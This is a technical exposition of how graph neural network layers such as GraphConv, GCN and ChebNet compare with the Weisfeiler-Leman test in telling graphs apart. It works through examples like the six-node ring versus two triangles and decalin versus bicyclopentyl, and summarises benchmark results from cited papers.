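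On a fixed graph, GraphConv has the same distinguishing power with the sign function as with ReLU. The choice of activation function matters more in the uniform setting, where one expression must work on graphs of all sizes. For functions that compute a number at each node, *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions* (2025) shows that ReLU can express strictly more in this setting than any activation that becomes constant for large positive and large negative inputs.

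### Existing weights and trained weights

Theorem 1 holds for all weights, so it applies to every trained GraphConv network. Theorem 2 gives no such guarantee for any particular network. Training minimises a loss on labelled examples, and if two differently coloured nodes have the same label, the loss does not directly penalise giving them the same vector.

A network can also separate nodes by too little to be useful. Amir and colleagues ran three layers of GCN message passing on 600 graphs from a standard benchmark collection and compared the resulting groups of nodes with those of 1-WL, so they did not test GraphConv directly. With one number per node, three analytic activations matched 1-WL on all 600 graphs, while ReLU failed on 17. ReLU still failed on 5 graphs with 50 numbers per node, and on none with 100. But even with the analytic activations, the features of the closest pair of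 differently coloured nodes were about $10^{-7}$ apart, against a typical distance of 0.1. That gap is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that networks usually use, and a classifier would need very large weights to act on it.

Morris and colleagues tested GraphConv with both random and trained weights. In the random version, they trained only the classifier on top. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine, a classical classification method, applied directly to the counts of 1-WL colours. All figures are percentages of graphs classified correctly.

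| Dataset | GraphConv, random | GraphConv, trained | 1-WL colour counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 70.7 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 69.4 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 47.3 | 47.7 | 51.5 |
| PTC-FM | 59.0 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| NCI1 | 58.6 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| MUTAG | 82.7 | 82.2 | 78.3 |
| PTC-MR | 51.2 | 59.0 | 61.3 |

Training made a large difference on NCI1 and PTC-MR and little elsewhere. The colour counts did better than trained GraphConv on six of the seven datasets, although the two methods provably have the same distinguishing power. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The networks had three layers and 64 numbers per node, and averaged the final node vectors instead of summing them as the theory requires. An average cannot distinguish a graph from two copies of itself. The two methods also used different classifiers, so the table does not show how much of the gap is due to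 shortcomings in training.

Trained networks sometimes come close to using the expressive power available to them. Xu and colleagues report that GIN fitted its training data almost perfectly on graph classification benchmarks, while weaker architectures often fell far short. Fitting the data only requires telling apart training graphs with different labels, which is less than reproducing every 1-WL colour.

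Bravo and colleagues cite experiments in which narrow networks, with four numbers per node, reached about 30% accuracy on some datasets and over 90% on others. They suspect that the low scores come from the training process rather than limited expressive power, because a single number per node is enough in principle, given an analytic activation and sufficient precision. In the same experiments, networks with 1,024 numbers per node were over 45 percentage points less accurate on test data than on training data for some datasets, whereas with four numbers per node the gap stayed below 5 points.

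## Structures GraphConv cannot see, and networks that can

On a six-node ring and on two separate triangles, which 1-WL cannot tell apart, a GraphConv layer reduces to one formula. If all features are equal, every node has the vector

$$h^{(t)} = \sigma\big(h^{(t-1)}W_1^{(t)} + 2\,h^{(t-1)}W_2^{(t)} + b^{(t)}\big).$$

The graph's structure enters the formula only through the factor 2, and a sum readout returns $6h^{(L)}$ in both cases. The same formula holds at all seven nodes of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate four-node ring.

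### Regular graphs and two hydrocarbons

A graph is $r$-regular if every node has exactly $r$ neighbours. Replacing the 2 in the formula with $r$ shows that any two $r$-regular graphs with the same number of nodes and equal features give the same output, even when both graphs are connected. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, use the prism (two triangles with an edge between each pair of corresponding corners) and $K_{3,3}$ (three nodes, each with an edge to each of three others). Both are connected 3-regular graphs with six nodes, but the prism contains two triangles and $K_{3,3}$ contains none.

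GraphConv also cannot distinguish some irregular graphs. Decalin and bicyclopentyl are hydrocarbons with ten carbon atoms each. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings connected by a bond. With the hydrogens left out, colour refinement ends with the same three colours in both molecules.

| Colour | Number of atoms in each molecule | Neighbours of each such atom |
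|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | one A, two B |
| B | 4 | one A, one C |
| C | 4 | one B, one C |

A GraphConv network therefore makes the same prediction for both, whatever its weights.

All these examples need cycles, because 1-WL never fails on graphs without them. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) cites a proof that 1-WL distinguishes any two non-isomorphic trees.

### Which patterns a network can count

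If two graphs contain different numbers of some pattern and 1-WL cannot distinguish them, no message-passing network can count that pattern on all graphs. Whether a network can count a pattern also depends on what counts as a copy. An ordinary copy needs only the pattern's edges, while an induced copy must also have no other edges among its nodes. A triangle contains three ordinary copies of the three-node path and no induced ones.

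| Pattern | Two triangles | Six-node ring |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 0 |
| Three-node path, induced copies | 0 | 6 |
| Three-node path, ordinary copies | 6 | 6 |
| Two edges with no node in common | 9 | 9 |

The first two rows show that message passing cannot count triangles or induced three-node paths. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) proves that message passing cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. For each pattern, the proof constructs two graphs that contain different numbers of induced copies but that message passing cannot distinguish.

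Ordinary copies are only a little easier to count. For graphs without features, the same paper cites a result that 1-WL can count only two kinds of pattern, stars and pairs of disjoint edges. Both counts depend only on the degrees $d_v$, which the first round of colour refinement provides. A star with $k \geq 2$ arms has $\sum_v \binom{d_v}{k}$ copies, and a graph with $m$ edges has $\binom{m}{2} - \sum_v \binom{d_v}{2}$ disjoint pairs. For the six-node ring, the second formula gives $15 - 6 = 9$.

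### What node labels change

Replacing one carbon with a nitrogen in the six-membered ring, and one in either of the two triangles, is enough to separate the graphs. After one round, both graphs have a nitrogen, two carbons next to it and three other carbons. They differ in the second round because each carbon next to the nitrogen in the ring also has a neighbour among the other three, whereas in the triangle the two carbons next to the nitrogen are neighbours of each other.

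More labels do not always help. If we put two nitrogens at opposite corners of the ring and one in each triangle, then in both graphs every nitrogen has two carbon neighbours and every carbon has one neighbour of each kind, so 1-WL still cannot tell the graphs apart. Atom types also do not help distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, even with the hydrogens included, because each atom of colour A has one hydrogen and all other carbons have two.

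In real datasets, the labels carry a lot of information before any message passing. Zopf counts a graph as identified if no non-isomorphic graph in the dataset has the same colour counts. On NCI1, a benchmark of 4,110 molecules, counting the atoms of each type identifies 56.34% of the molecules. Counting all atoms without regard to type identifies 0.28%.

### Colouring groups of nodes

The $k$-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, $k$-WL, colours ordered $k$-tuples of nodes instead of single nodes. It works as follows.

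1. The first colour of a tuple $(s_1, \dots, s_k)$ records which of its entries coincide, which share an edge, and what features they have.
2. For each position $j$, the procedure replaces $s_j$ by every node of the graph in turn and collects the colours of the resulting tuples in a multiset.
3. HASH combines the tuple's old colour with these $k$ multisets, in order, to give the new colour. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no colour splits.

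In this version, 2-WL is only as powerful as 1-WL, but from $k = 2$ onwards each increase in $k$ separates graphs that the previous test could not. Folklore $k$-WL, another version, is as powerful as $(k+1)$-WL here, and papers often don't make clear which one they mean. *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters* (2023) notes that folklore $k$-WL can count induced copies of every pattern with $k+1$ nodes. Counting triangles needs folklore 2-WL, which is 3-WL in the numbering used here.

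Morris and colleagues turned this idea into a network, the $k$-GNN. To save memory they used sets of $k$ different nodes in place of ordered tuples. Two sets are neighbours if they have $k-1$ nodes in common. The initial vector of a set $s$ encodes the subgraph formed by its nodes, and each layer is a GraphConv layer with sets in the role of nodes:

$$f_k^{(t)}(s) = \sigma\Big(f_k^{(t-1)}(s)\,W_1^{(t)} + \sum_{u \in N(s)} f_k^{(t-1)}(u)\,W_2^{(t)}\Big).$$

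Theorems 1 and 2 carry over, so a $k$-GNN can match the set version of $k$-WL, but sets carry less information than tuples. *Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (Liu, Yu and Ji, 2022) places the set version for $k = 3$ strictly between 1-WL and 3-WL.

With $k = 3$, the initial vectors already separate the two triangles from the six-node ring. Each graph has 20 sets of three nodes. In the two triangles, 2 of these sets form a triangle and 18 contain a single edge. In the ring, 6 form a path, 12 contain a single edge and 2 contain none.

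With $k = 2$ the network still cannot separate the two graphs. Both have 15 pairs of nodes, 6 of them edges and 9 non-edges. In both graphs, every edge has 2 edges and 6 non-edges as neighbouring pairs, and every non-edge has 4 of each. Morris and colleagues also define a local $k$-GNN, which keeps a neighbouring set only if the node removed and the node added are joined by an edge. They introduced it to handle larger datasets and to prevent overfitting, but it is also more powerful on this example, where one layer of the local 2-GNN separates the graphs. Moving one end of an edge to the next node along gives another edge in a triangle but a non-edge in the ring.

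### The 2018 experiments

Morris and colleagues tested hierarchical $k$-GNNs, in which each set of nodes starts with its subgraph type and the sum of its members' learned vectors. The 1-2-3-GNN combines one such network on pairs with another on triples. One test used QM9, a dataset of 133,385 small molecules with twelve computed properties. The baseline, 1-GNN, was similar to GraphConv but used a small network inside the sum to process bond types and lengths. The table gives mean absolute errors for six of the properties.

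| Property | 1-GNN | Best $k$-GNN | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthalpy $H$ | 2.23 | 0.0419 | 98.1% |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 0.00124 | 0.00018 | 85.5% |
| Electronic spatial extent | 34.1 | 21.5 | 37.0% |
| Gap between HOMO and LUMO energies | 0.0049 | 0.0046 | 6.1% |
| Dipole moment | 0.493 | 0.473 | 4.0% |
| HOMO energy | 0.00321 | 0.00328 | none |

HOMO and LUMO are the highest occupied and lowest unoccupied molecular orbitals. The higher-order networks had more parameters than the 1-GNN, but adding layers to the 1-GNN until its parameter count matched theirs did not improve it in any experiment.

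The pattern of gains suggests an explanation based on molecule size, which has little to do with triangles. The error fell by between 37.0% and 98.5% on the eight properties that tend to grow with the size of the molecule, and by at most 6.1% on the other four. All the networks averaged their final vectors, which removes the number of atoms from the 1-GNN's readout. An average over pairs can restore it, because the share of pairs that are bonded shrinks as a molecule grows. Part of the 98.1% reduction may therefore come from information that a 1-GNN with a sum readout would also have had.

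In graph classification, the 1-2-3-GNN beat the 1-GNN on all seven benchmark datasets, by 1.8 to 3.9 percentage points. But a support vector machine on 1-WL colour counts did better than the 1-2-3-GNN on four of the seven, including NCI1, where it scored 83.1% against 76.2%.

The main drawback is memory use. A graph with 25 nodes has 2,300 sets of three nodes, and one with 1,000 nodes has about 166 million. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that also covers classical networks, concludes that memory of order $n^k$ restricts these methods to small graphs.

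### Subgraphs and node identifiers

Subgraph networks run ordinary message passing on many small pieces of the graph. In *Nested Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang and Li, 2021), the network copies the subgraph within $h$ steps of each node, runs message passing on the copy, and pools the result into a new vector for that node. A final readout combines the new vectors.

For $h = 1$, the copy around a node of a triangle is the whole triangle, with degrees 2, 2 and 2. The copy around a node of the six-node ring is a path, with degrees 1, 2 and 1. The central node has degree 2 in both copies, but its neighbours' degrees differ, and pooling over the whole copy captures that difference. *Local Fragments, Global Gains* (2023) proves that 1-WL on local subgraphs can count triangles and four-node cycles exactly. Decalin and bicyclopentyl need $h = 2$, at which a copy can contain a whole five-membered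 ring but not a whole six-membered one.

Zhang and Li prove that their network can distinguish almost all pairs of $r$-regular graphs of equal size, if $r$ is at least 3 and grows slowly enough with the number of nodes. It still cannot distinguish some highly symmetric pairs, namely strongly regular graphs with equal parameters. If each copied neighbourhood has at most $c$ nodes, the network increases computation by a constant factor that depends on $c$. But in a dense graph, even a one-step neighbourhood can contain most of the nodes. Navuluru and colleagues report that subgraph networks of this kind use $O(n(n+|E|))$ memory.

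Liu and colleagues avoid the copies by adding a second sum to the usual neighbour sum, taken over the edges that join two neighbours of the node. This makes the layer strictly stronger than 1-WL with little extra computation on sparse graphs. On CLUSTER, a node classification benchmark, it was 12.0 percentage points more accurate than GIN. But an edge between two neighbours of a node always forms a triangle with that node, so on a graph without triangles the second sum is empty and the layer reduces to GIN. It therefore cannot separate decalin from bicyclopentyl, neither of which contains a triangle.

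Another approach is to give every node an identifier, such as a random number. A network can then check whether a walk of three steps returns to the number it started from, which happens in a triangle but never in a six-node ring. Zopf cites a proof that message passing with random initial features can approximate any function on graphs of a fixed size. But the output then depends on the random numbers, so the same graph may get different predictions on different draws. Structural features, such as a mark on each node that lies in a triangle, avoid this problem because they are computed from the graph before message passing begins. However, someone has to choose the patterns in advance, and finding large ones is slow.

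### Whether the limit matters on real datasets

Zopf ran 1-WL on eleven standard benchmarks. One round identified more than 94% of the non-isomorphic graphs in ten of them, and three rounds identified at least 96% in all eleven. He also computed an upper bound on accuracy by giving all graphs with the same colour counts the most common label among them. The table shows some of the results in per cent. The IMDB and REDDIT graphs have no node labels.

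| Dataset | Identified, 1 round | Identified, 3 rounds | Ceiling, 3 rounds | Ceiling without node labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 32.32 | 96.34 | 100.00 | 96.81 |
| NCI1 | 94.18 | 100.00 | 99.83 | 99.42 |
| PROTEINS | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.73 | 97.48 |
| IMDB-B | 100.00 | 100.00 | 88.60 | 88.60 |
| IMDB-M | 100.00 | 100.00 | 63.27 | 63.27 |
| REDDIT-M-5K | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

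The ceilings for the IMDB datasets are low because of the data, not because of a weakness in 1-WL. Only 19% of the graphs in IMDB-M are unique, and many of the duplicates have different labels. No deterministic network that treats isomorphic graphs alike could do better.

Networks in use are much further from perfect accuracy than these ceilings, so Zopf concludes that expressive power is not what limits them. If a more powerful network does better on such data, he thinks the improvement must have another cause. His own training runs show that other factors can limit accuracy. A one-layer GIN fitted 99.34% of NCI1, close to the one-round ceiling of 99.54%, but only 57.33% of REDDIT-M-5K, where the ceiling is 100%.

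The ceilings measure only whether a model could memorise the dataset, not how well it would do on new graphs. If every graph has its own colour counts, a lookup table achieves 100% even with random labels. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* constructs datasets in which one round of 1-WL distinguishes every pair of graphs, so Zopf's ceiling would be 100%. In experiments with 1,000 such graphs in two classes, GIN's test accuracy was between 47.9% and 49.0%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 100% when each node also had a feature marking whether it lay in a particular subgraph.

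The same paper uses the margin $\lambda$, which is half the gap between the two classes in the space of graph vectors, to explain when such features help. If all the vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$, the VC dimension of the classifiers with this margin is of order $r^2/\lambda^2$. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, and a smaller value gives a better guarantee on new data. Extra distinguishing power can move graphs apart within a class as well as between classes. For one variant of the colour-count method, the paper proves that the margin grows if the smallest increase in squared distance between classes exceeds the largest increase within a class. It also gives examples in which added power shrinks the distance between two graphs.

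Its results on real benchmarks, with all node labels removed, are mixed. For a linear classifier on colour counts, marking nodes in triangles raised training accuracy on PROTEINS from 79.9% to 89.1%, but test accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.3%. On ENZYMES, marking triangles and four-node cycles raised test accuracy from 34.1% to 40.6%. The neural networks gained more consistently. GIN with subgraph features beat plain GIN on all the benchmarks, and by at least 7 percentage points on ENZYMES. Removing the labels favours the more powerful methods, because atom types would have supplied some of the same information as the subgraph features.

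On ENZYMES, the average margin fell slightly, from 0.023 to 0.020, but test accuracy still improved because the classifier fitted the training data better. This contradicts how *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* summarises this research, as showing that higher expressivity helps only when it leads to larger margins.

Zopf is right that 1-WL can tell apart nearly all the graphs in these benchmarks, but more powerful networks may still owe some of their gains to their power. A network that can distinguish every graph in a dataset may still be unable to count five-node cycles. When *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* used that count as the label for random graphs with 20 nodes and edge probability 0.2, colour counts predicted it correctly for 4.3% of test graphs, and for 68.8% once the nodes in five-node cycles were marked. Marking those nodes comes close to giving away the answer, so the experiment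 shows what extra power can do when a task depends on a known pattern, but not how often real tasks depend on one.

### From a yes-or-no test to a distance

Distinguishing power is a coarse measure because two graphs count as distinguished however small the difference between their vectors. *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that two graphs may differ in only one node's vector, and that flipping one bit in the network's stored weights could erase the difference. The tiny gaps that Amir and colleagues measured are a concern for the same reason.

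One reply is to keep the 1-WL limit and add a distance. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) defines a WL metric as a symmetric function $\rho$ that satisfies the triangle inequality and has

$$\rho(G,H) = 0 \iff \text{1-WL cannot distinguish } G \text{ from } H.$$

A simple distance between two graphs adds up the differences in their colour counts over all rounds. After one round, the four-node path has two nodes of degree 1 and two of degree 2, while the three-armed star has three of degree 1 and one of degree 3. That round contributes $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$ to the distance. This distance is still crude because it treats any two different colours as equally far apart, even if their computation trees are nearly the same.

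With a distance between graphs, one can ask how much of the difference between two graphs a network's vectors preserve, which the yes-or-no test does not answer. Message-passing networks still cannot distinguish graphs at distance zero. The six-node ring and the two triangles are at distance zero under every WL metric, and so are decalin and bicyclopentyl.

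## How GCN and ChebNet differ from GraphConv in what they distinguish

GraphConv can match 1-WL exactly, whereas two older, widely used layers, GCN and ChebNet, differ from it. GCN (Kipf and Welling, 2017) separates some nodes one round earlier than 1-WL but gives equal vectors to others that 1-WL separates immediately. ChebNet (Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst, 2016) can distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, which 1-WL cannot, provided it uses a particular number computed from each whole graph.

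### The three layers side by side

Without bias terms, the layers are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{GraphConv:}\quad & H^{(t)} = \sigma\big(H^{(t-1)}W_1 + A H^{(t-1)} W_2\big)\\
\text{GCN:}\quad & H^{(t)} = \sigma\big((D+I)^{-1/2}(A+I)(D+I)^{-1/2}\,H^{(t-1)}W\big)\\
\text{ChebNet:}\quad & H^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} T_k(\tilde L)\,H^{(t-1)}W_k\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. The ChebNet formula uses Chebyshev polynomials $T_k$ and a rescaled graph Laplacian $\tilde L$, both explained below. For a single node $v$ of degree $d_v$, the GCN layer is

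$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{1+d_v}\,h_v^{(t-1)}W + \sum_{u\in N(v)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+d_v)(1+d_u)}}\,h_u^{(t-1)}W\Big).$$

Adding $I$ to $A$ makes every node one of its own neighbours. The square roots shrink messages to and from high-degree nodes, so deleting one edge also changes the coefficients on nearby edges.

| | GraphConv | GCN | ChebNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for a node and its neighbours | separate | shared | one matrix per polynomial term |
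| Degree normalisation | none | by both nodes' degrees | by both nodes' degrees |
| Reach of one layer | 1 step | 1 step | $K-1$ steps |

Geerts and colleagues call a network degree-aware if its messages may depend on the degrees of the sender and the receiver, and anonymous if they depend only on the two nodes' vectors. GraphConv is anonymous and GCN is degree-aware.

### How GCN gets one round ahead

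On a path of six nodes, 1-WL needs two rounds to separate the ends, the nodes next to them and the two in the centre. A single GCN layer can do it. With every feature and the weight equal to 1, the values before the activation are

- $\frac12 + \frac{1}{\sqrt6} \approx 0.908$ at the ends,
- $\frac13 + \frac{1}{\sqrt6} + \frac13 \approx 1.075$ next to the ends,
- $\frac13 + \frac13 + \frac13 = 1$ in the centre.

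In GCN's first layer, the message from an end node already has a coefficient that depends on that node's degree. In 1-WL, a node's degree first affects its own colour in round 1, so it can affect its neighbours' colours only in round 2.

**Theorem 3** (Geerts and colleagues). For every degree-aware network and every number of layers $t$, $c^{(t+1)} \sqsubseteq h^{(t)}$, which means that nodes with the same 1-WL colour after $t+1$ rounds have the same vector after $t$ layers.

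The proof builds an anonymous network that simulates the degree-aware network, using one extra layer. In the first layer, every node sends the number 1 to its neighbours. The sum at each node is its degree, which the node appends to its vector. Later layers can then use the degrees, so layer $t+1$ can compute the messages of the degree-aware layer $t$. By Theorem 1, the anonymous network cannot separate nodes that still share a colour after $t+1$ rounds.

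A GCN with $L$ layers should therefore be compared with $L+1$ rounds of 1-WL. The extra round makes no difference once the colour classes have stopped splitting. A GCN cannot distinguish the six-node ring from two triangles, or decalin from bicyclopentyl, however many layers it has.

The lead over 1-WL comes only from normalising by the sender's degree. Normalising by the receiver's degree gives no lead, because a node can count its neighbours while it adds up their messages and then divide by the count in the same round. Geerts and colleagues show that layers which normalise only by the receiver's degree, such as a plain average over neighbours, are never ahead of 1-WL.

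### Nodes that plain GCN merges

Carbon monoxide is a graph with two nodes and one edge. Let carbon have the feature vector $(1,0)$ and oxygen $(0,1)$. Both nodes have degree 1, so every coefficient in the GCN formula is $\frac12$, and the layer computes

$$\tfrac12(1,0)W + \tfrac12(0,1)W = \big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\big)W$$

at both atoms. No choice of weights, bias or activation separates them, and further layers cannot recover the difference. 1-WL starts with two colours here and keeps them apart. GraphConv can do the same: with $W_1 = I$ and $W_2 = \frac12 I$, carbon gets $(1,\frac12)$ and oxygen gets $(\frac12,1)$ before the activation.

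A GCN layer gives the same vector to any two adjacent nodes that have all their other neighbours in common, because it sums over a node and its neighbours together, and this set is the same for both nodes. For example, in a triangle with no edges to other nodes, one GCN layer gives all three nodes the same vector, whatever their features were.

GCN can also fail to detect differences in degree, even though its formula includes node degrees. In an $r$-regular graph where all nodes have the same features, each node adds up $r+1$ equal terms, each with coefficient $1/(r+1)$, so the coefficients sum to 1 for every $r$. Plain GCN therefore cannot distinguish the six-node ring from the prism. 1-WL separates them in its first round, and GraphConv can also separate them, because the neighbour sums are 2 in the ring and 3 in the prism.

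Geerts and colleagues found that four common variants of GCN also fail to reproduce 1-WL. One of them uses the matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}+I$, which gives a node's own vector weight 1. It computes the same vector for a red node with two green and two blue leaves as for a green node with two red and two blue leaves. Each leaf's message has weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot1} = \frac12$, so two leaves of one colour contribute as much as the centre's own vector, and both centres end up with one unit of each colour.

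### Restoring the difference with one parameter

A small change repairs these failures. The modified layer weights the node's own vector by a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which training can adjust:

$$H^{(t)} = \sigma\big((D+I)^{-1/2}(A+pI)(D+I)^{-1/2}H^{(t-1)}W - q\big).$$

Kipf and Welling had already suggested, on empirical grounds, a trade-off parameter $p$ that weights a node's own features relative to its neighbours'. With $p=\frac12$, GCN distinguishes carbon, which gets $(\frac14,\frac12)W$, from oxygen, which gets $(\frac12,\frac14)W$. It also distinguishes the ring from the prism, because the coefficients now sum to $(2+p)/3 \approx 0.833$ in the ring and $(3+p)/4 = 0.875$ in the prism.

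Geerts and colleagues prove a general result by adapting their construction for GraphConv, in which each node counts its neighbours by colour and adds $p$ in the position of its own colour. Degree normalisation multiplies each node's counts by a factor that depends on its degree, so two nodes with different counts could have equal results. For nodes of different degrees, this happens only if $p$ satisfies an equation such as $(i+p)/j = \alpha$, where $i$ and $j$ are whole numbers and $\alpha$ is a fixed ratio. A given graph produces finitely many such equations, each with one solution for $p$, so almost every $p$ avoids all of these collisions.

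They state that the modified layer can match 1-WL round for round, but this fails in the first layer. The layer multiplies the vector of a degree-3 neighbour by $1/\sqrt4 = \frac12$ and that of a degree-15 neighbour by $1/\sqrt{16} = \frac14$. Suppose $v$ has one red neighbour of degree 3 and two blue neighbours of degree 15, while $w$ has one blue neighbour of degree 3 and two red neighbours of degree 15. If $v$ and $w$ have equal features, their first-layer vectors agree for every $p$ and $W$, although 1-WL separates them in round 1. The proof fails here because nodes with the same colour may have different degrees at this stage. After one layer with a suitable $p$, the vectors determine the degrees and the rest of the argument works. On a given graph, the modified GCN therefore needs at most one more layer than the number of rounds 1-WL needs.

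### From the Laplacian to ChebNet

ChebNet comes from signal processing, where a filter strengthens some frequencies in a signal and weakens others. On a graph, the normalised Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ supplies the frequencies. Applied to a list $x$ with one number per node, it gives

$$(Lx)_v = x_v - \sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{x_u}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}.$$

On a regular graph, the normalized Laplacian $L$ replaces each node's value with the difference between that value and its neighbours' average. It factors as $L = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,U^T$, where the columns of $U$ are eigenvectors, patterns of node values that $L$ only rescales. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 2, and patterns that change more from node to node have larger eigenvalues. On the six-node ring, the constant pattern has eigenvalue 0, and the pattern that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ has eigenvalue 2.

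A filter multiplies each pattern's share of $x$ by a number $\Phi(\lambda)$, so its output is $U\,\mathrm{diag}(\Phi(\lambda))\,U^Tx$. Some early spectral networks learned a separate number for every eigenvalue. *Analyzing the Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks in a Spectral Perspective* (Balcilar, Renton and colleagues, 2021) points out that this requires multiplying by $U$ and that the learned numbers do not carry over to graphs of other sizes. A polynomial $\Phi$ avoids both problems. Since $U\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)^k\,U^T = L^k$, the filter becomes $\theta_0x + \theta_1Lx + \theta_2L^2x + \dots$, which needs no eigenvectors. Each multiplication by $L$ carries information across one edge.

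ChebNet builds its polynomial from the Chebyshev polynomials

$$T_0(x) = 1,\qquad T_1(x) = x,\qquad T_k(x) = 2x\,T_{k-1}(x) - T_{k-2}(x),$$

whose values stay between $-1$ and $1$ as long as $x$ does. The eigenvalues of $L$ therefore have to be moved into that interval. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest of them, $\tilde L = \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}L - I$ does this. Replacing the numbers $\theta_k$ by weight matrices $W_k$ gives the ChebNet layer.

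GCN simplifies the ChebNet layer. With two terms and $\lambda_{\max}$ set to 2, $\tilde L$ equals $-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ and ChebNet computes $\sigma(HW_0 - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}HW_1)$. This is GraphConv with degree normalisation, and it can distinguish carbon from oxygen. Kipf and Welling set $W_1 = -W_0$, which gives the matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}+I$ that fails on the two stars, and then moved the self-connection inside the normalisation. GCN therefore merges carbon and oxygen because its two terms share weights rather than because it uses the Laplacian.

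### What K counts

Here $K$ is always the number of terms, as in the survey by Navuluru and colleagues, where the sum runs from 0 to $K-1$. Elsewhere the sum runs to $K$, which is then the degree of the polynomial. *Position*, by Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), uses both conventions in different parts.

The difference is largest at $K=1$. Counted as terms, the layer keeps only $T_0(\tilde L) = I$ and becomes

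$$H^{(t)} = \sigma\big(H^{(t-1)}W_0\big).$$

If $K$ counts the terms in ChebNet's polynomial, a layer with $K=1$ contains neither $A$ nor $D$, so it processes each node separately and the edges have no effect on the output. Stacking such layers doesn't change this, and a graph-level readout depends only on the multiset of node features. If $K$ is the polynomial's degree, $K=1$ gives two terms, and the layer also collects messages from direct neighbours. Readers of an experiment with $K=1$ therefore need to know which convention the software used.

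Test accuracy may not reveal that a network ignores the edges. Balcilar, Héroux and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, trained an MLP on the node features alone, which amounts to ChebNet with $K=1$, and compared the percentage of graphs it classified correctly with the percentages for networks that use the graph.

| Dataset | MLP without edges | GCN | GIN | ChebNet, 3 to 5 terms |
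|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 86.6 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| PTC | 62.9 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| PROTEINS | 74.3 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| ENZYMES | 30.8 | 49.0 | 55.8 | 63.8 |

On the first three datasets, the MLP trails by at most 3.1 points, less than the typical variation between test folds. A good score on MUTAG is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about bonds, but on ENZYMES the edges clearly matter.

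### When the largest eigenvalue helps

If two graphs have the same $\lambda_{\max}$, multiplying by $\tilde L$ is an ordinary degree-aware message-passing step with the same formula on both. By Theorem 3, $L$ ChebNet layers with $K \geq 2$ terms cannot separate nodes that share a colour after $L(K-1)+1$ rounds of 1-WL. Balcilar and colleagues prove that ChebNet is no more powerful than 1-WL in this case, as does *Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2022).

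If two graphs have different values of $\lambda_{\max}$, ChebNet can distinguish them even when GraphConv cannot, because $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on the whole graph. It equals 2 exactly when some connected component with at least one edge has no odd cycle. Decalin has only even cycles, so its value is 2. Bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings, and its value is 1.8418.

To see the effect, take one layer that uses only the term $T_1(\tilde L) = \tilde L$, with equal features, weight 1 and no activation. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the list with a 1 at every node, and $n$ the number of nodes. The sum readout gives

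$$\mathbf 1^T\tilde L\,\mathbf 1 = \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}\,\mathbf 1^TL\,\mathbf 1 - n, \qquad \mathbf 1^TL\,\mathbf 1 = \sum_{\{u,v\}\in E}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v}}\Big)^2.$$

Only edges between nodes of different degree contribute to the second sum. Each molecule has four bonds between an atom of degree 3 and an atom of degree 2, which contribute 0.0673 in total. The readout is therefore $-9.9327$ for decalin and $-9.9269$ for bicyclopentyl. The difference is small, so a classifier would need large weights or further layers to make much use of it.

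Balcilar and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem. If 1-WL cannot distinguish two graphs, then $\mathbf 1^TL\,\mathbf 1$ is the same for both. If this value is also positive and the graphs have different $\lambda_{\max}$, the readouts differ, so ChebNet distinguishes the graphs.

### Regular graphs

On a regular graph with equal features, the largest eigenvalue gives no help. Every node equals its neighbours' average, so $L\mathbf 1 = 0$. Whatever $\lambda_{\max}$ is, it only rescales zero:

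$$\tilde L\,\mathbf 1 = \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}\cdot 0 - \mathbf 1 = -\mathbf 1, \qquad T_k(\tilde L)\,\mathbf 1 = (-1)^k\,\mathbf 1.$$

The six-node ring has $\lambda_{\max} = 2$ and the two triangles have $\lambda_{\max} = 1.5$, yet ChebNet gives the same output for both. It also cannot distinguish the ring from the prism, because the degree also drops out of the formula, so it is weaker than 1-WL on that pair. Some implementations use the unnormalised Laplacian $D - A$, which sends $\mathbf 1$ to zero on every graph. If all nodes have equal features, such a network gets no information from the edges.

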